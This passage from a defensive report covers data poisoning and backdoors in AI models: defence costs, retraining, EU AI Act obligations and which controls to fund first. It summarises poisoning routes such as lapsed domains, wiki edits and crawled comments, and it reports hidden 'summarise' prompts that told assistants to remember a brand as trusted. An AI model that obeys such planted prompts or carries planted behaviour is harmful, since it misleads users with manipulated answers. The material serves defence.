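The developer needs at least 21 models to withstand ten poisoned examples and at least 501 to withstand 250. With 501 models, each would be trained on about 0.2% of the data. That may be feasible for a small image classifier, but a language model would learn little from such a small share, and long written answers are hard to combine by vote. The guarantee also fails if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, as the manufacturer's would.

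The manufacturer should therefore keep what it needs to repeat the training, including the data, the settings and the previous model. If it discovers a bad contributor, it can remove that person's examples and train again. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces a detected attack back to the training examples responsible. This works only if the manufacturer still has the data.

A new fine-tuning run costs little in computing. In *Pick Your Poison*, each run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for around 1,000 examples. Even if a run on the manufacturer's set took 20 times as long, it would cost less than $30 at $2 an hour. Staff time to find the poison and repeat the tests would probably cost more. Poison in the original pretraining data could be more expensive to fix, since Graf and colleagues note that it may require retraining a model from scratch.

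After release, the manufacturer watches for changes in the assistant's answers. The NSA suggests that slow changes usually come from shifts in the incoming data, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. This rule is useful for systems that keep learning. For a model that no longer learns, a sudden change is more likely to come from new inputs, and a backdoor may cause no visible change for months.

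### What official guidance recommends

American companies are not required to follow either government document. The NSA guidance, co-written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only makes recommendations. CISA's notice about it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), just encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

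A company shouldn't count on the volume of clean data alone to remove a backdoor. The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely weakened a backdoor. Extra data may still help against general damage, or if the new examples contradict the planted behaviour.

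The guidance also says that effective poisoning can cost as little as $60, but nobody showed that the images $60 would buy could change a model. A company that uses the guidance to justify a budget should instead cite the $1,000 limit from Carlini and colleagues' training test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding, but Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. Article 15 leaves the choice of measures to the provider, the company responsible for the system, and doesn't mention hashes, waiting periods or sampling. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence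 Act* (2025) points out that unintentional faults can also change a model's output, so records of where data came from are useful even without an attack.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, an article from SCL, a society for technology law. The date for embedded systems was previously 2 August 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and older summaries, including one by Digital Policy Alert, still give that date.

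A company can come under these rules without training a model. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates. The company may count as the provider of a high-risk system. If so, it would have to show that the system resists data poisoning, even though it has never seen the data used to train the underlying model.

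The amended law gives such a company some help. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Volunteers who publish a free dataset would probably be exempt, if a dataset counts as a component.

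Other amendments may reduce companies' obligations, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which high-risk requirements it will limit for products that other EU laws already regulate just as strictly. The rules will generally cover a system that is already on the market when they begin to apply only if its design later changes significantly, although special provisions cover systems for public authorities. Some companies therefore can't yet know exactly what evidence they will need, but nearly all would need to know where their data came from.

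### The attacker's costs and the defender's

Researchers have priced some parts of the attacks in dollars, but they have measured the drawbacks of the defences mainly in lost data and delay.

| Attack | Published cost to the attacker | Published cost of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains in image lists | $60 a year for 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M; up to $1,000 for images aimed at ten targets | Checking hashes discards 62% of the CC3M images still online |
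| Edits before a Wikipedia snapshot | No price; about 6.5% of edits would succeed | One day's delay; labour not measured |
| Comments in web crawls | No price; about 6,300 accepted comments for 250 pages | Removing comments loses useful text; amount not measured |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | $75 to $150 in computing to select them; price of placing them unknown | Labour of reading the examples not measured |

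Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, while a company must check everything it uses. But comparing the $60 cost of an attack with a security engineer's salary would be misleading, because the salary also pays for protection against many other problems.

However, defenders can share their costs. Once a maintainer publishes hashes, every user can check their downloads against them, and when Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to a popular download tool, nobody else had to write one. If companies vetted the same list separately, they would all pay for the same work. A company that depends heavily on a public dataset might get more protection by helping its maintainers than by building a private checking system.

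### What to pay for first

A control is worth its price if

cost of the control < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Nobody has published a reliable figure for either term on the right. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes how poisoned data could upset forecasts and stop production lines, but doesn't estimate the losses. A company has to estimate for itself what a wrong answer would cost, and that cost varies enormously between an assistant that drafts emails and one that approves payments.

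Companies have good reason to spend on defending against other attacks first. Attackers who can get what they want by sending a deceptive message to an employee, or to the AI system itself, have little reason to wait months for a model to learn from a planted page. Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 hidden prompts meant to make AI assistants favour a brand, ITPro reports. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. They were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and they instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it changes the assistant's memory and leaves the model's training untouched. The attempts varied in success, but they show businesses choosing a method that costs almost nothing and can work the same day.

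Companies have the most reason to adopt the cheap controls now, because some of them can't be applied retroactively. A company that didn't save the dataset it downloaded in 2026 can't find out in 2028 what the files contained, or which contributor supplied a suspicious example. A model may stay in use for years after someone poisoned its training data, so the company could need those records long after the people who built the model have left.

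Companies that train their own models should first pin dataset versions, record sources, keep copies of the data, and read a sample from every source in a fine-tuning set. These steps also help with ordinary errors and legal questions. Companies that retrain on users' input should check that data before each run. Voting systems and consensus filters can wait unless a wrong answer could injure someone or cost a lot of money. Companies that only buy models have no use for either, and would do better to limit what the model can do without a person's approval. Requiring approval for payments, for example, lets a person stop those triggered by a backdoor or a malicious email.
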